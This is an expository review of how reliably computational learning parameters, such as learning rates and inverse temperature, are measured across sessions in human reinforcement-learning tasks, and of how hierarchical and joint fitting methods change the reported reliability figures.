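The participants lived in the United States and signed up through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person did only one of the two tasks and was paid only after the second session. Even so, the bandit task fell from 142 players in the first session to 93 in the second, and the reversal task fell from 154 to 64. Schaaf and colleagues removed people who, in either session, ran out of time on more than a fifth of the trials, said they had misunderstood the task, or chose the better option less than 55% of the time. This left 69 people in the bandit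 task and 47 in the reversal task.

### Agreement after five weeks

The table gives the Pearson correlations between the two sessions for the model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The last column is the simulated ceiling for hierarchical fitting.

| Task and parameter | Maximum likelihood | Maximum a posteriori | Hierarchical | Simulated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit: inverse temperature | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
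| Bandit: gain learning rate | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Bandit: loss learning rate | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Reversal: inverse temperature | about 0 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Reversal: gain learning rate | 0.11 | −0.15 | about 0 | 0.59 |
| Reversal: loss learning rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

These correlations are low. With maximum likelihood, a person's inverse temperature in the first session barely predicts their inverse temperature in the second, in either task. Hierarchical fitting raises the correlation for inverse temperature considerably, but the correlations for both learning rates in the bandit stay near 0.2. For most parameters, the intraclass correlations are almost the same as the Pearson correlations.

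The same people gave much more stable answers to questionnaires. Schaaf and colleagues had them fill in a 20-item personality test after each session, and its five scales correlated between 0.68 and 0.93 over the five weeks. Scores on ten puzzles from Raven's matrices, a test of visual reasoning, correlated at 0.60. Even the answers to "are you relaxed right now?" correlated at 0.77, higher than any learning parameter. The participants were therefore unlikely to have been clicking at random, although people may also remember how they described themselves last time.

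Simple counts of behaviour had intermediate reliability. Win-stay, the share of wins after which a person repeats the choice, correlated across sessions at 0.53 in the bandit and 0.63 in the reversal task. Lose-shift, the share of losses after which a person switches, correlated at 0.48 and 0.55. Accuracy correlated at only 0.28 in the bandit, but at 0.50 in the reversal task.

Win-stay is fairly stable while the gain learning rate is not, even though a person who learns a lot from wins should tend to repeat them. This is probably because gain learning rates in these data are high, and above a certain point a higher rate hardly changes behaviour. For example, at the average inverse temperature in the bandit simulations, 5.25, a person who has just won a dollar on their first try with a new pair of pictures repeats the choice with probability 0.96 if their gain learning rate is 0.6, and 0.985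 if it is 0.8. Few sessions are long enough to tell these two rates apart. At such high rates, the tendency to repeat wins depends mostly on the inverse temperature, which is the more stable parameter in both tasks.

An equally large difference in the loss learning rate is much easier to detect. After losing a dollar on the first try, a person with a loss learning rate of 0.15 repeats the choice with probability 0.31, and a person with a rate of 0.35 repeats it with probability 0.14. The simulated ceilings, around 0.85 for the loss learning rate and around 0.6 for the gain learning rate, fit this explanation.

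### How much of the shortfall is measurement error?

To obtain the ceilings, Schaaf and colleagues simulated 100 artificial people, whose parameters they drew from the distribution in the first session. Any disagreement between an artificial person's two sessions must come from chance in the outcomes and choices, or from the fitting.

If these errors are the only source of noise in the estimates, the observed correlation is roughly the correlation between people's true parameters in the two sessions multiplied by the ceiling. Dividing the hierarchical result by the ceiling therefore gives a rough estimate of how stable the underlying parameters were:

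| Parameter | Bandit | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gain learning rate | 0.35 | about 0 |
| Loss learning rate | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The small samples can't explain why the correlations fall short of their simulated ceilings. With 69 people, a correlation of 0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.43, well below the ceiling of 0.86. In the other five pairs, the correlation and its ceiling don't overlap either, even allowing for the imprecision of a ceiling estimated from 100 simulated people.

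Schaaf and colleagues concluded that their participants' learning parameters really changed between sessions. That may well be right, but the simulation supports it only if people learn in the way the model describes. Schaaf and colleagues note that some participants may stop learning and stick with one option. Someone who did this in both sessions could still get two different learning rates, because when they settle on an option depends on which outcomes they see first. The ceiling would also be too high if real people differ less than the simulated ones. So it is safer to treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of changes in the person.

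How stable the parameters appear can also depend heavily on the choice of model. Schaaf and colleagues could not settle whether their 47 participants also updated the value of the option they had *not* picked, by inferring that when one option wins, the other would probably have lost. They therefore reported a second model with an extra parameter, κ, for how strongly people do this. The two models fit the choices about equally well. In the reversal task, however, adding κ halved the correlation for the loss learning rate under hierarchical fitting, from 0.56 to 0.28. It also raised the maximum a posteriori correlation for the inverse temperature from 0.53 to 0.70, the highest for any parameter in the study. κ itself was unstable, and with hierarchical fitting Schaaf and colleagues could not recover it even in simulated people.

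### Two weeks with a restless bandit

Mkrtchian and colleagues got better results from their four-box task. They recruited healthy adults aged 19 to 38 from a university's pool of volunteers, and 50 of the original 54 came back about two weeks later. For three of these, the fitted distribution of at least one parameter had several peaks, so there was no sensible single estimate, and the researchers left them out of the model results. The remaining 47 gave these absolute-agreement ICCs, with each session fitted separately:

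| Parameter | ICC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning rate | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| Punishment learning rate | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.77 |
| Reward sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.70 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Lapse | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

The lapse parameter, which represents random choices, was unreliable across sessions because it barely varied between people in the first session and, relatedly, Mkrtchian and colleagues could not recover it well from simulated data. They suggest replacing it with a constant.

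The fitted parameters were not clearly more reliable than simple counts of choices. The probability of staying with a box had an ICC of 0.46 after a win, 0.54 after a loss and 0.66 after an empty box. Mkrtchian and colleagues still prefer the parameters because a count of repeated choices can't separate how fast someone learns from how much they care about the outcome. That is a fair reason to use a model, though it doesn't imply that the scores will be more stable.

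Several things could explain why learning rates were so much more stable here than in Schaaf and colleagues' bandit. The gap between sessions was shorter, and the participants were young volunteers. The task itself may matter more. When the odds never change, a player can work out the better picture in the first dozen trials, and the remaining trials provide little evidence about learning. In a restless bandit, the player has to keep learning until the end.

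A newer and larger study by Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, retested 115 British adults online after 14 days. Participants did five tasks, including a 200-trial restless bandit with four options, similar to the earlier study's task. When the researchers fitted the sessions separately, the mean reliability across the parameters of all five tasks was 0.43. They describe the reliability as good to excellent in their abstract, but that description depends on joint models, which gave a mean of 0.64. Reliability also varied widely between parameters. In one task, about biases towards the more rewarding of two responses, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero under every method.

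### Predicting the second session from the first

Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested stability by using the parameters fitted to a person's first session to predict their choices two weeks later. Before each choice in the second session, the model calculated the probability that the person would pick each box, based on the outcomes they had seen so far that day. On average, it gave the box they picked a probability of 42%, compared with 25% for guessing.

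Much of that success could come from things everybody does, such as returning to boxes that have recently paid out. So Mkrtchian and colleagues repeated the prediction with other participants' parameters, and the person's own parameters did better (p = 0.003). But when they used the group's average parameters from the first session, the person's own parameters had no detectable advantage (p = 0.30).

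The two comparisons seem to conflict, but a short calculation shows why both results are likely at this level of reliability. Suppose a parameter has the same average and the same variance, σ², in both sessions, and the two sessions correlate at r. A researcher wants to guess someone's value in the second session. The average squared errors of three possible guesses are:

- the person's own earlier value: 2(1 − r)σ²
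- the group average: σ²
- the earlier value of a randomly chosen other person: 2σ²

A person's own earlier value predicts their later value better than a stranger's does whenever r is above zero, but better than the group average does only when r is above 0.5. Most of Mkrtchian and colleagues' reliabilities were between 0.45 and 0.63, so a person's own estimates should be about as good as the average or slightly better. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it concerns parameters rather than choices and because hierarchical fitting had already pulled the estimates somewhat towards the average. Still, it shows that predicting better than other people's parameters do is quite a weak test of whether a parameter describes an individual.

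A fourth guess, the group average plus a fraction r of the person's earlier distance from it, does better than all three. Its squared error is (1 − r²)σ². With r = 0.6 that is 0.64σ², compared with 0.80σ² for the person's own earlier value and σ² for the group average. A first session with this reliability is therefore useful, but its estimate should be adjusted toward the average in this way.

### Learning rates read from stated predictions

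Some tasks avoid the trade-off between learning rate and inverse temperature by asking people to state what they expect. In *Consistency within change*, Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024) had 219 people in the UK do one of these, the predictive-inference task, twice, an average of 81 days apart.

The participant sees a circle and places a "bucket" somewhere on its edge to catch a particle that will fly out from the centre. The particles land around one spot, with some scatter. On each trial, the spot has a 12.5% chance of jumping to a new random place, which makes about 24 change-points in 200 trials. After each particle, the participant can move the bucket. The learning rate on that trial is the distance they moved it divided by the distance they missed by. If the bucket was at 100 degrees, the particle landed at 140 and the participant moves the bucket to 120, the learning rate is 20/40, or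 0.5. There is no choice rule to fit, so no inverse temperature can trade off with the learning rate.

Loosen and colleagues found that each person's median learning rate had an ICC of 0.67 on the two trials before a change-point and 0.66 on the two trials after. They also used a regression to predict each movement of the bucket from the size of the miss. The weight on the miss, which is a kind of average learning rate, had an ICC of 0.74. Schaaf and colleagues, who wrote before the Loosen paper was published, quote reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.82 for the same task, which is higher than most of the published figures. They may have quoted the ICC for the average of two sessions, which is always higher than the ICC for a single session and would be 0.80 instead of 0.66.

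Loosen and colleagues also measured people's consistency within one session by comparing trials around odd-numbered and even-numbered change-points, which helps separate measurement error from change. In the first session, consistency was 0.88 for trials before a change-point and 0.86 for trials after. Noise within the session can therefore explain only part of the drop to 0.67 and 0.66 across sessions. Correcting for it gives a correlation of about 0.75 between people's underlying learning rates in spring 2020 and in the following summer.

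The participants' confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, changed more. They were almost perfectly consistent within a session, at 0.96, but their ICC across sessions was only about 0.52. A recovery test or a longer session would not have improved the ICC much, because the ratings contained little noise and people's confidence, or the way they used the scale, had changed between sessions.

Predicting where a particle will land differs from learning which picture pays, and people might well be steadier at one than at the other, so we can't yet conclude that learning rates are stable and that choice tasks just measure them badly. Even in the prediction task, reliability was poor for the more elaborate measures. Loosen and colleagues used a Bayesian model to calculate, on each trial, how likely it was that the spot had just jumped and how uncertain a good learner should be. They then estimated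 how strongly each person's updating responded to these two quantities. These estimates had ICCs of 0.18 and 0.00 and were inconsistent even within a session.

### Why group results replicate when individual scores don't

In the bucket task, the learning rate on change-point trials, when the particle suddenly lands far away, had an ICC of only 0.16, meaning that 16% of the variance lay between people. Behaviour on these trials was extremely regular, and the ICC was low because people hardly differed. Nearly everyone moved the bucket almost all the way to the new spot, so their learning rates were close to 1.

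An effect can replicate in a group even when individual scores are unreliable, for example when people differ little from one another. A test for a group effect checks whether the average differs from zero, or from another condition, by more than chance would produce given the spread of scores. Differences between people add to that spread and make the effect harder to detect, but a high ICC requires them. A task that makes everybody behave alike is therefore good for demonstrating a general fact about learning but bad for ranking people.

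Averaging across people can also make unstable estimates look stable. Suppose learning rates have a variance of 0.01 between people and 0.03 within a person from one session to the next, so that the ICC is 0.25. One person's two estimates will typically differ by about 0.25, which makes them useless for most purposes. But if 69 people take part, their errors largely cancel, and the group's averages in the two sessions will typically differ by only about 0.03.

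In *Behavioral, computational and self-reported measures of reward and punishment sensitivity*, Vrizzi, Najar and colleagues (2025) had participants do a popular reinforcement-learning task twice, about five months apart. The group averages replicated very well, for both the behaviour and the fitted parameters, but the test-retest reliability of individual scores was low. The behavioural measures correlated mostly with one another and were generally unrelated to mental health symptoms. Pike and colleagues contrast their more favourable results with these and note that Vrizzi and colleagues did not use hierarchical Bayesian fitting. The difference between a two-week and a five-month gap could also matter.

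*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* retested 39 people after two weeks on a task where they learn whether to trust advice that is sometimes misleading. It used a model of how people adjust when the world becomes more changeable. Most of the model's parameters had ICCs below 0.5, about as low as the plain behavioural scores, although the group as a whole responded as the theory predicted. In recovery tests, measurement noise accounted for a substantial part of the unreliability and practice for a smaller part, but much of the variation within people remained unexplained.

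Schaaf and colleagues make the related point that low reliability doesn't rule out comparisons between groups, such as patients and healthy volunteers. These comparisons do need more participants, though. If the two groups truly differ by 0.8 standard deviations and the parameter has a reliability of 0.4, the observable difference shrinks to about 0.5. A study with an 80% chance of detecting it then needs about 60 people in each group instead of about 25. Even with enough participants to detect the average difference, researchers can't tell from one new person's learning rate which group that person belongs to.

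Kalender, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Computational Parameters Versus Manifest Behavior for Decisional Flexibility*, gave a two-armed bandit with reversals to 179 adults, some with psychosis-spectrum disorders and some with no diagnosis. The ICCs ranged from 0.24 to 0.54 for the raw behaviour and from 0.30 to 0.61 for model parameters. Practice effects did not explain the low values. Reliability was generally a little higher in the healthy adults, although the difference was not significant. The opposite might have been expected, since a clinical sample usually varies more, which makes patients easier to tell apart. Kalender and colleagues suggest that a single diagnosis may cover people who are quite different from one another.

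They fitted a regression that predicts choices from earlier choices and outcomes, and a hidden Markov model. The second model assumes that the person moves between mental states that affect their choices but that the researcher can't observe. The parameters of these models aren't learning rates, so the problem is somewhat wider, and the low reliabilities can't be peculiar to the learning equation with α and β.

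### How many people a reliability study needs

The analyses by Schaaf and colleagues and by Mkrtchian and colleagues included between 47 and 69 people per task. Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025) examined whether that is enough in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*. They first collected data from a larger group, who did a reversal task with 150 trials and nine reversals and repeated it about 12.5 days later. Of the 222 people who finished both sessions, 150 remained in the analysis. The largest excluded group was 58 people who performed no better than chance in at least one session.

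In this group, the best-fitting model had one learning rate and separate sensitivities for wins and losses, and it also updated the option the person had not chosen. All three parameters had good to excellent reliability when Williams and colleagues estimated the priors from the whole group. With maximum likelihood, their reliability was poor, as in Schaaf and colleagues' data. Both findings match those of *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, whose analysis Williams and colleagues had copied. The parameters of the best model that used inverse temperatures instead of sensitivities were less stable, with reliability ranging from poor to good.

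They then used these data to simulate 1,000 studies for each measure, each with up to 300 people. In each simulated study, they calculated reliability from the first 10 people, then the first 11, and so on, and recorded when each share of the variance came within 0.05 of its true value and stayed there. The share of variance between people had settled in 80% of the simulated studies by 68 participants for the typical model parameter and 167 for the typical behavioural measure. For model parameters, it took about 124 participants to settle in 95% of the studies. The parameters probably needed fewer people because they were more reliable, and it takes fewer people to estimate a high correlation precisely than a moderate one.

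Even these numbers may be a little optimistic for a reader who mainly cares about the ICC. Williams and colleagues calculate the between-person share of variance in a way that leaves some error variance in it. With two sessions, an error of 0.05 in that share corresponds to an error of about 0.10 in the ICC, so a study of 68 people can easily report an ICC of 0.50 when the true value is 0.60.

The simulations also showed that, among studies of the same size, the ICC rose and fell with chance differences in the variance between people. Shifts between the sessions had little or no effect on it. A small sample that happens to include two or three very unusual learners will make a measure look reliable, and the same measure may look poor without them.

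This should lower confidence in any ranking of parameters within a single small study. Mkrtchian and colleagues describe the reliability of their learning rates as good and that of their sensitivities as fair, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two bandit studies, since the loss learning rate in one correlated at 0.21 across sessions in 69 people, while the punishment learning rate in the other had an ICC of 0.63 in 47 people.

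### Which parameters do better, and where studies disagree

Learning from losses has often looked more stable than learning from gains, though not always. Two further studies bear on this. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* had people play a game-like learning task many times over. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* retested 57 people after at least ten days on a task that sets the chance of reward against the risk of something unpleasant. The reliabilities for all five tasks are:

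| Task | Learning rate for gains | Learning rate for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with fixed odds, five weeks | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Reversal task, five weeks | about 0 | 0.56 |
| Restless bandit, two weeks | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Gamified task, repeated runs | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Approach-avoidance task, ten days or more | 0.40 to 0.77 | −0.45 |

There was no real difference in stability between gain and loss learning rates in the first and third tasks, but loss learning rates were clearly more stable in the second and fourth. High gain learning rates would explain some of this, because high rates are hard to tell apart using a person's choices. But they can't explain why the gain learning rate in the reversal task showed no agreement between sessions when its ceiling was 0.59.

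The −0.45 in the last row is hard to interpret as a fact about people, because it would mean that those who learned fastest from punishment in the first session tended to learn slowest in the second. The correlation comes from a joint model of both sessions. The retest used different pictures and hidden odds, and the punishment learning rate was lower on average the second time. Something about the repeat evidently affected this parameter in particular, since the others in the same model had reliabilities of at least 0.40. Given this result and the 0.63 from the restless bandit, researchers can't look up a single reliability for the punishment learning rate and apply it to a new task.

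The studies also differ on whether learning rates are more stable than the parameters for how closely choice follows value. In Schaaf and colleagues' data, the inverse temperature was more stable, though only slightly in the reversal task. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' data, the learning rates were slightly more stable than the sensitivities. In the gamified task, reward sensitivity had an ICC of 0.34, between the ICCs of the two learning rates. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* repeated a battery of three bandit tasks after six weeks. ICCs ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 for value-guided exploration, which does a similar job to the inverse temperature, and from 0.30 to 0.51 for directed exploration, the tendency to seek out uncertain options.

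Findings are more consistent about which parameters to avoid. Parameters that hardly vary between people, or that researchers can't recover from simulated choices, have poor test-retest reliability across studies. Examples include the lapse parameter, κ, and the learning rate at change-points, although Loosen and colleagues could measure the last of these quite consistently within a session.

The length of the gap doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement. The bucket task had some of the highest reliabilities despite an 81-day gap, while some of the lowest came from one of the shortest gaps. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, retested 49 people after only about three days. Each of the three options in their reversal task combined a landscape, an animal and a vehicle.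 Choosing the option with the target image, such as a cat, made a reward likely, and the target changed without warning every 20 to 30 trials. Accuracy had an ICC of 0.28, while the questionnaires in the same study had ICCs from 0.75 to 0.93.

Ordinary reinforcement-learning models described these choices poorly, so Guitart-Masip and colleagues used a hidden Markov model with three parameters. The first, how likely the person thinks a reward is when the target is in the chosen option, had an ICC of 0.24. The second, how likely the person thinks no reward is when the target isn't there, had an ICC of about zero. The third, how often the person expects the target to change, had an ICC of 0.48. The researchers also recovered this third parameter best from simulated choices, with a correlation of 0.91. A person's way of learning has little time to drift in three days, so a good part of the unreliability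 in this task probably came from the measurement.

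## How the fitting method changes the reliability figure

Researchers can get very different reliabilities from the same choices. Hierarchical fitting raised several of Schaaf and colleagues' correlations well above the maximum likelihood figures, and methods that fit both sessions together often give even higher figures. Part of the increase comes from removing measurement error and part from a change in what the figure measures.

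### What shrinkage does to a correlation

Shrinkage, the pull of a hierarchical model towards the group average, follows a simple formula when true values and errors both have normal distributions. The new estimate is

group average + w × (raw estimate − group average)

where w is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With a between-person variance of 0.02 and an error variance of 0.03, w is 0.4. If the group's average learning rate is 0.5, someone with a raw estimate of 0.8 ends up at 0.62.

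Shrinkage doesn't change the correlation between sessions if everyone's estimate is equally noisy, because the same w applies to everyone and changes of scale don't affect a correlation. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, show that shrinkage raises the correlation only when some people's estimates are noisier than others'.

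In their example, people's true values never change and have a standard deviation of 1. Half the sample has estimates with a standard error of 0.5, and the other half has estimates with a standard error of 2. The two sessions correlate at 0.8 within the precise group and at 0.2 within the noisy group. Without shrinkage, the correlation across the whole sample is only 0.32, because the noisy group's estimates account for most of the variance. With the right amount of shrinkage, it rises to 0.68. Shrinkage pulls the noisy group's estimates close to the average, where they hardly affect the correlation, but the ranking of people within that group is as unreliable as before.

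Learning tasks easily produce this kind of mixture, because the choices of people with low inverse temperatures reveal little about their learning rates. Katahira and colleagues cite an online study in which about 20% of participants seemed to be careless and had much lower inverse temperatures than the rest. If the careless group includes the patients being studied, such as people with ADHD, high reliability in the whole sample may not apply to those patients.

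### The correction for attenuation

Dividing a retest correlation by its simulated ceiling is an example of what psychologists call the correction for attenuation. To explain why it works, Katahira and colleagues write the observed correlation as a product of three others: the correlation between people's true values in the two sessions, and the correlation between true and estimated values within each session. When both sessions are equally accurate, this simplifies to

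observed correlation = true stability × measurement reliability

The correction uses the simulated ceiling as its estimate of measurement reliability. Schaaf and colleagues didn't publish this correction, but applying it to their bandit task gave a stability of 0.24 for the loss learning rate. If that is right, even a perfect measurement would have raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.24, so longer sessions would have helped little.

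The correction assumes that the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real ones do. In the simulations, loss learning rates had a standard deviation of 0.16. If the real standard deviation were half that and the errors stayed the same size, the ceiling would drop from 0.86 to about 0.61 and the corrected stability would rise to about 0.35. That is still low, so an error in the assumed spread probably can't explain the low stability by itself.

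It also assumes that the errors in the two sessions are independent. If they were, each ceiling should equal the square of the correlation between true and recovered values. The squares and the ceilings don't match:

| Bandit parameter | Squared recovery correlation | Simulated ceiling | Stability using the square | Stability using the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
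| Gain learning rate | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Loss learning rate | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

A likely reason is that each person's estimates are off in the same direction in both sessions. For example, a person's inverse temperature may distort their estimated learning rate in a similar way each time. The gain learning rate could therefore be much more stable than the ceiling suggests, while the loss learning rate looks unstable either way.

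The most important assumption is that people learn as the model describes, and no adjustment to these numbers can test it. The correction also increases the sampling error along with the estimate. With 69 people, the 95% interval for the inverse temperature's reliability runs from about 0.19 to 0.59 before the correction and from about 0.24 to 0.73 after it, even if the ceiling is exactly right.

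### Letting each session inform the other

A joint model estimates true stability directly, without a separate division. It treats each person's two learning rates, one per session, as a pair drawn from a group distribution. That distribution has an average and a spread for each session, and a correlation between the two sessions' learning rates, which the model estimates together with its other parameters. When the estimated correlation is high, the model uses each person's choices in one session to improve its estimate for the other.

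Researchers can then report either the correlation the model estimates between people's true values in the two sessions, or a correlation calculated afterwards from each person's best estimate for each session. The second figure tends to be too high because each person's two estimates share errors. For example, if a lucky run of wins makes someone's January learning rate look too high, the joint model will raise their February estimate too.

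Suppose each session measures a parameter with a reliability of 0.40, and people's true values in the two sessions correlate at 0.60. In a large sample, three analyses of the same data would give:

- 0.24 from separate fits
- 0.60 from inside a joint model
- 0.81 from the joint model's point estimates

The relevant figure is 0.24 for how well one session's score predicts the next session's score, and 0.60 for whether the underlying characteristic lasts. The 0.81 doesn't measure either. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* adds that jointly fitted point estimates can bias later analyses, and recommends using the full range of plausible values for each person instead.

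Katahira and colleagues object to calling the figure estimated inside the model a "reliability" because it leaves out estimation error, which is one of the main things reliability is supposed to measure. The figure can therefore be high when a characteristic is stable but the task measures it badly.

### The same reversal task under different methods

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022), by Maria Waltmann and colleagues. Forty healthy adults did a reversal task twice, a week apart. In each session they made 160 choices between two cards. One card won ten cents 80% of the time and lost ten cents otherwise, and the cards swapped odds five times. The researchers left out two people who performed at chance, because such extreme scores could have inflated the reliability.

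The reliability of even those measures that require no learning model depended on the analysis. The table gives intraclass correlations for the same 38 people. Perseveration here means choosing the worse card again after two losses in a row.

| Measure | Simple proportions | Separate regressions | Joint regression, point estimates | Inside the joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
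| Perseveration | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Switching after a win | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Switching after a loss | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Although the separate regressions were hierarchical, they gave no higher reliability than simple proportions. Most of the increase in reliability came from linking the sessions. For the accuracy measure, about half of that increase disappears when reliability is estimated within the model.

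The fitting method mattered even more for the learning parameters. The best-fitting model had one learning rate and separate sensitivities for wins and losses. Its reliability was very poor for every parameter with maximum likelihood, poor to moderate with a weak fixed prior, and fair to excellent with a prior estimated from the group. Fitting both sessions together gave the highest reliability.

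Waltmann and colleagues then generated 100 artificial datasets from this model and refitted them. The average ICC for the learning rate was 0.19 with maximum likelihood, 0.24 with the weak prior and 0.71 with the hierarchical method. The simulated people were the same each time, so the fitting method alone caused the difference. But hierarchical fitting didn't make every parameter more reliable. In a more complex model with inverse temperatures, the gain learning rate had an average ICC of −0.04, −0.10 and −0.18 under the same three methods.

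They also simulated 500 datasets in which people's true tendencies correlated across sessions at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For yes-or-no data, separate fits gave correlations well below the true value, joint point estimates gave correlations somewhat above it, and the correlation estimated inside the model showed no obvious bias. This is good evidence that the estimate from inside the model can measure stability accurately. However, each simulated person had a fixed probability of saying yes throughout a session, so the simulations didn't include any learning.

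### Joint fits of other tasks

Mkrtchian and colleagues fitted a joint model to both sessions of their restless bandit task. They reported only the correlations estimated within the model, because they knew that correlating point estimates would inflate the reliabilities. The correlation between sessions was 0.71 for the reward learning rate and 0.85 for the punishment learning rate. Giving both sessions the same group distribution without linking each person's two sets of parameters barely changed the reliabilities, so the difference came from the link, as it did in the reversal task.

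Sullivan-Toole, Haines and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, reported even larger increases. In this task, people draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks offer bigger wins but lose money over time, and the other two gain money. Fifty undergraduates did the task once, and 46 did it again about a month later. The usual score is the share of cards from the good decks. The researchers compared this score with a five-parameter learning model, whose parameters include learning rates for gains and losses and a tendency to repeat choices.

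The next table compares the reliability figures from separate and joint fits in the two studies. The last column divides the separate-fit figure by the joint-fit figure. If the joint model is right, the correction for attenuation implies that this ratio is roughly the measurement reliability of a single session.

| Task and measure | Separate fits | Inside the joint model | Implied measurement reliability |
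|---|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit: reward learning rate | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Restless bandit: punishment learning rate | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Restless bandit: reward sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Restless bandit: punishment sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Iowa: share of good decks | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Iowa: reward learning rate | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Iowa: punishment learning rate | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
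| Iowa: sensitivity to how often a deck wins | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Iowa: tendency to repeat choices | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Iowa: forgetting of past choices | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Researchers can check these ratios against a recovery test. For example, if simulated choices showed that a single session measures the Iowa reward learning rate with a reliability of 0.8, measurement error alone could not explain the increase from 0.39 to 0.73.

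The joint figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the Iowa punishment learning rate runs from 0.33 to 0.99, or from poor to nearly perfect stability.

Joint fitting did almost nothing to improve reliability for Schaaf and colleagues, who used the model in which people also update the value of the option they didn't choose. In the bandit, the correlation for the inverse temperature went from 0.46 to 0.44, and the one for the loss learning rate fell from 0.27 to 0.08. In the reversal task, these correlations rose from 0.52 to 0.59 and from 0.28 to 0.37, while the one for the gain learning rate stayed near zero. The correlations were still low after joint fitting, even though correlations between jointly fitted point estimates usually come out too high.

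When Schaaf and colleagues tested the joint model on simulated people whose parameters never changed, the estimates from the two sessions agreed almost perfectly, so the model can detect high stability when it exists. But the true reliability in that simulation was 1, the maximum, so the simulation could not show whether the model overstates stability.

### Removing noise or building in stability

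Joint models may give higher reliability than separate fits because they recover real stability that noise hides in the separate fits, or because a model designed to link two sessions tends to produce linked estimates.

Sullivan-Toole and colleagues reject the sceptical reading because joint fitting barely changed the simple score, and because the five parameters ended up with different reliabilities despite having the same prior on the correlation. That prior gave equal weight to every value from −1 to 1, so it did not favour stability. Pike and colleagues make a similar argument, citing reward-bias parameters whose reliability stayed at zero even in a joint model, and call this an important rebuttal to critics.

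These results show that joint fitting doesn't make everything look stable. They are weaker evidence on whether it exaggerates a correlation that already exists. A share of 100 card choices contains little random error, so a joint model has little to correct, and a parameter with no correlation between sessions gives the model nothing to amplify. Finding a few correlations of zero also doesn't answer Katahira and colleagues' main objection, which is that the reliability figure leaves out measurement error.

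Correlations with questionnaires could provide better evidence, because the questionnaires played no part in the fit. If joint fitting removes noise, these correlations should get stronger. In the Iowa study, the correlation between the first session's punishment learning rate and general depressive distress rose from 0.28 to 0.40 with joint fitting. Other correlations fell, such as the one between the second session's reward learning rate and positive mood, which went from 0.31 to 0.27. With about 50 people and dozens of correlations, these results are weak support at best for the idea that joint fitting removes noise.

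Simulations in which people's true parameters change are more informative. Katahira and colleagues simulated a reversal task in which true learning rates correlated at about 0.76 across sessions. Jointly fitted point estimates correlated more strongly than that, so they overstated stability. The correlation estimated within the model was about right when more than 60% of the simulated people had high inverse temperatures, and too low when fewer did. This suggests that estimating the correlation within the model doesn't overstate stability, at least when the fitted model matches the way people learn.

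Real people's choices may not follow the fitted model. For example, if someone has a lasting habit of repeating choices and the model has no habit parameter, the habit could show up as a low learning rate. A joint fit could then make the learning rate look stable when only the habit was. A steady learning rate could also look unstable if the person approaches the task with a different strategy each time.

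To decide between the interpretations for a particular study, researchers would need to simulate both sessions with the study's number of people and trials. They could set the true correlation to 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and see what each method estimates. They could repeat this with simulated people who have habits or switch strategies, while still fitting the simpler model. If a method often produced 0.85 when the true correlation was 0.6, researchers would have much less reason to trust a reported 0.85.

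For now, the favourable reading seems more likely for the restless bandit, because its separate fits already agreed fairly well and the joint figures imply plausible levels of measurement error. The Iowa results depend much more on the joint model being right. Joint fitting also can't fully solve low reliability, since it improved reliability so little for Schaaf and colleagues' participants.

### One person's estimate

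The correlation for the group can rise with almost no improvement in any one person's estimate. In the example with a measurement reliability of 0.40 and a true correlation of 0.60, switching from separate fits to a joint model raises the reported correlation from 0.24 to 0.60. But the typical error in one person's estimate falls only from 0.77 to 0.74 of the group's standard deviation. For a person whose estimate is exactly average, the 95% range of plausible values still covers about 85% of the group.

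Better measurement helps only modestly. If the punishment learning rate in the restless bandit has a true stability of 0.85 and a measurement reliability of 0.75, as the joint fit implies, the typical error in a person's estimate is 0.50 standard deviations with one session and 0.44 with both. Even with both sessions, the plausible range for an average person would cover about 60% of the group.

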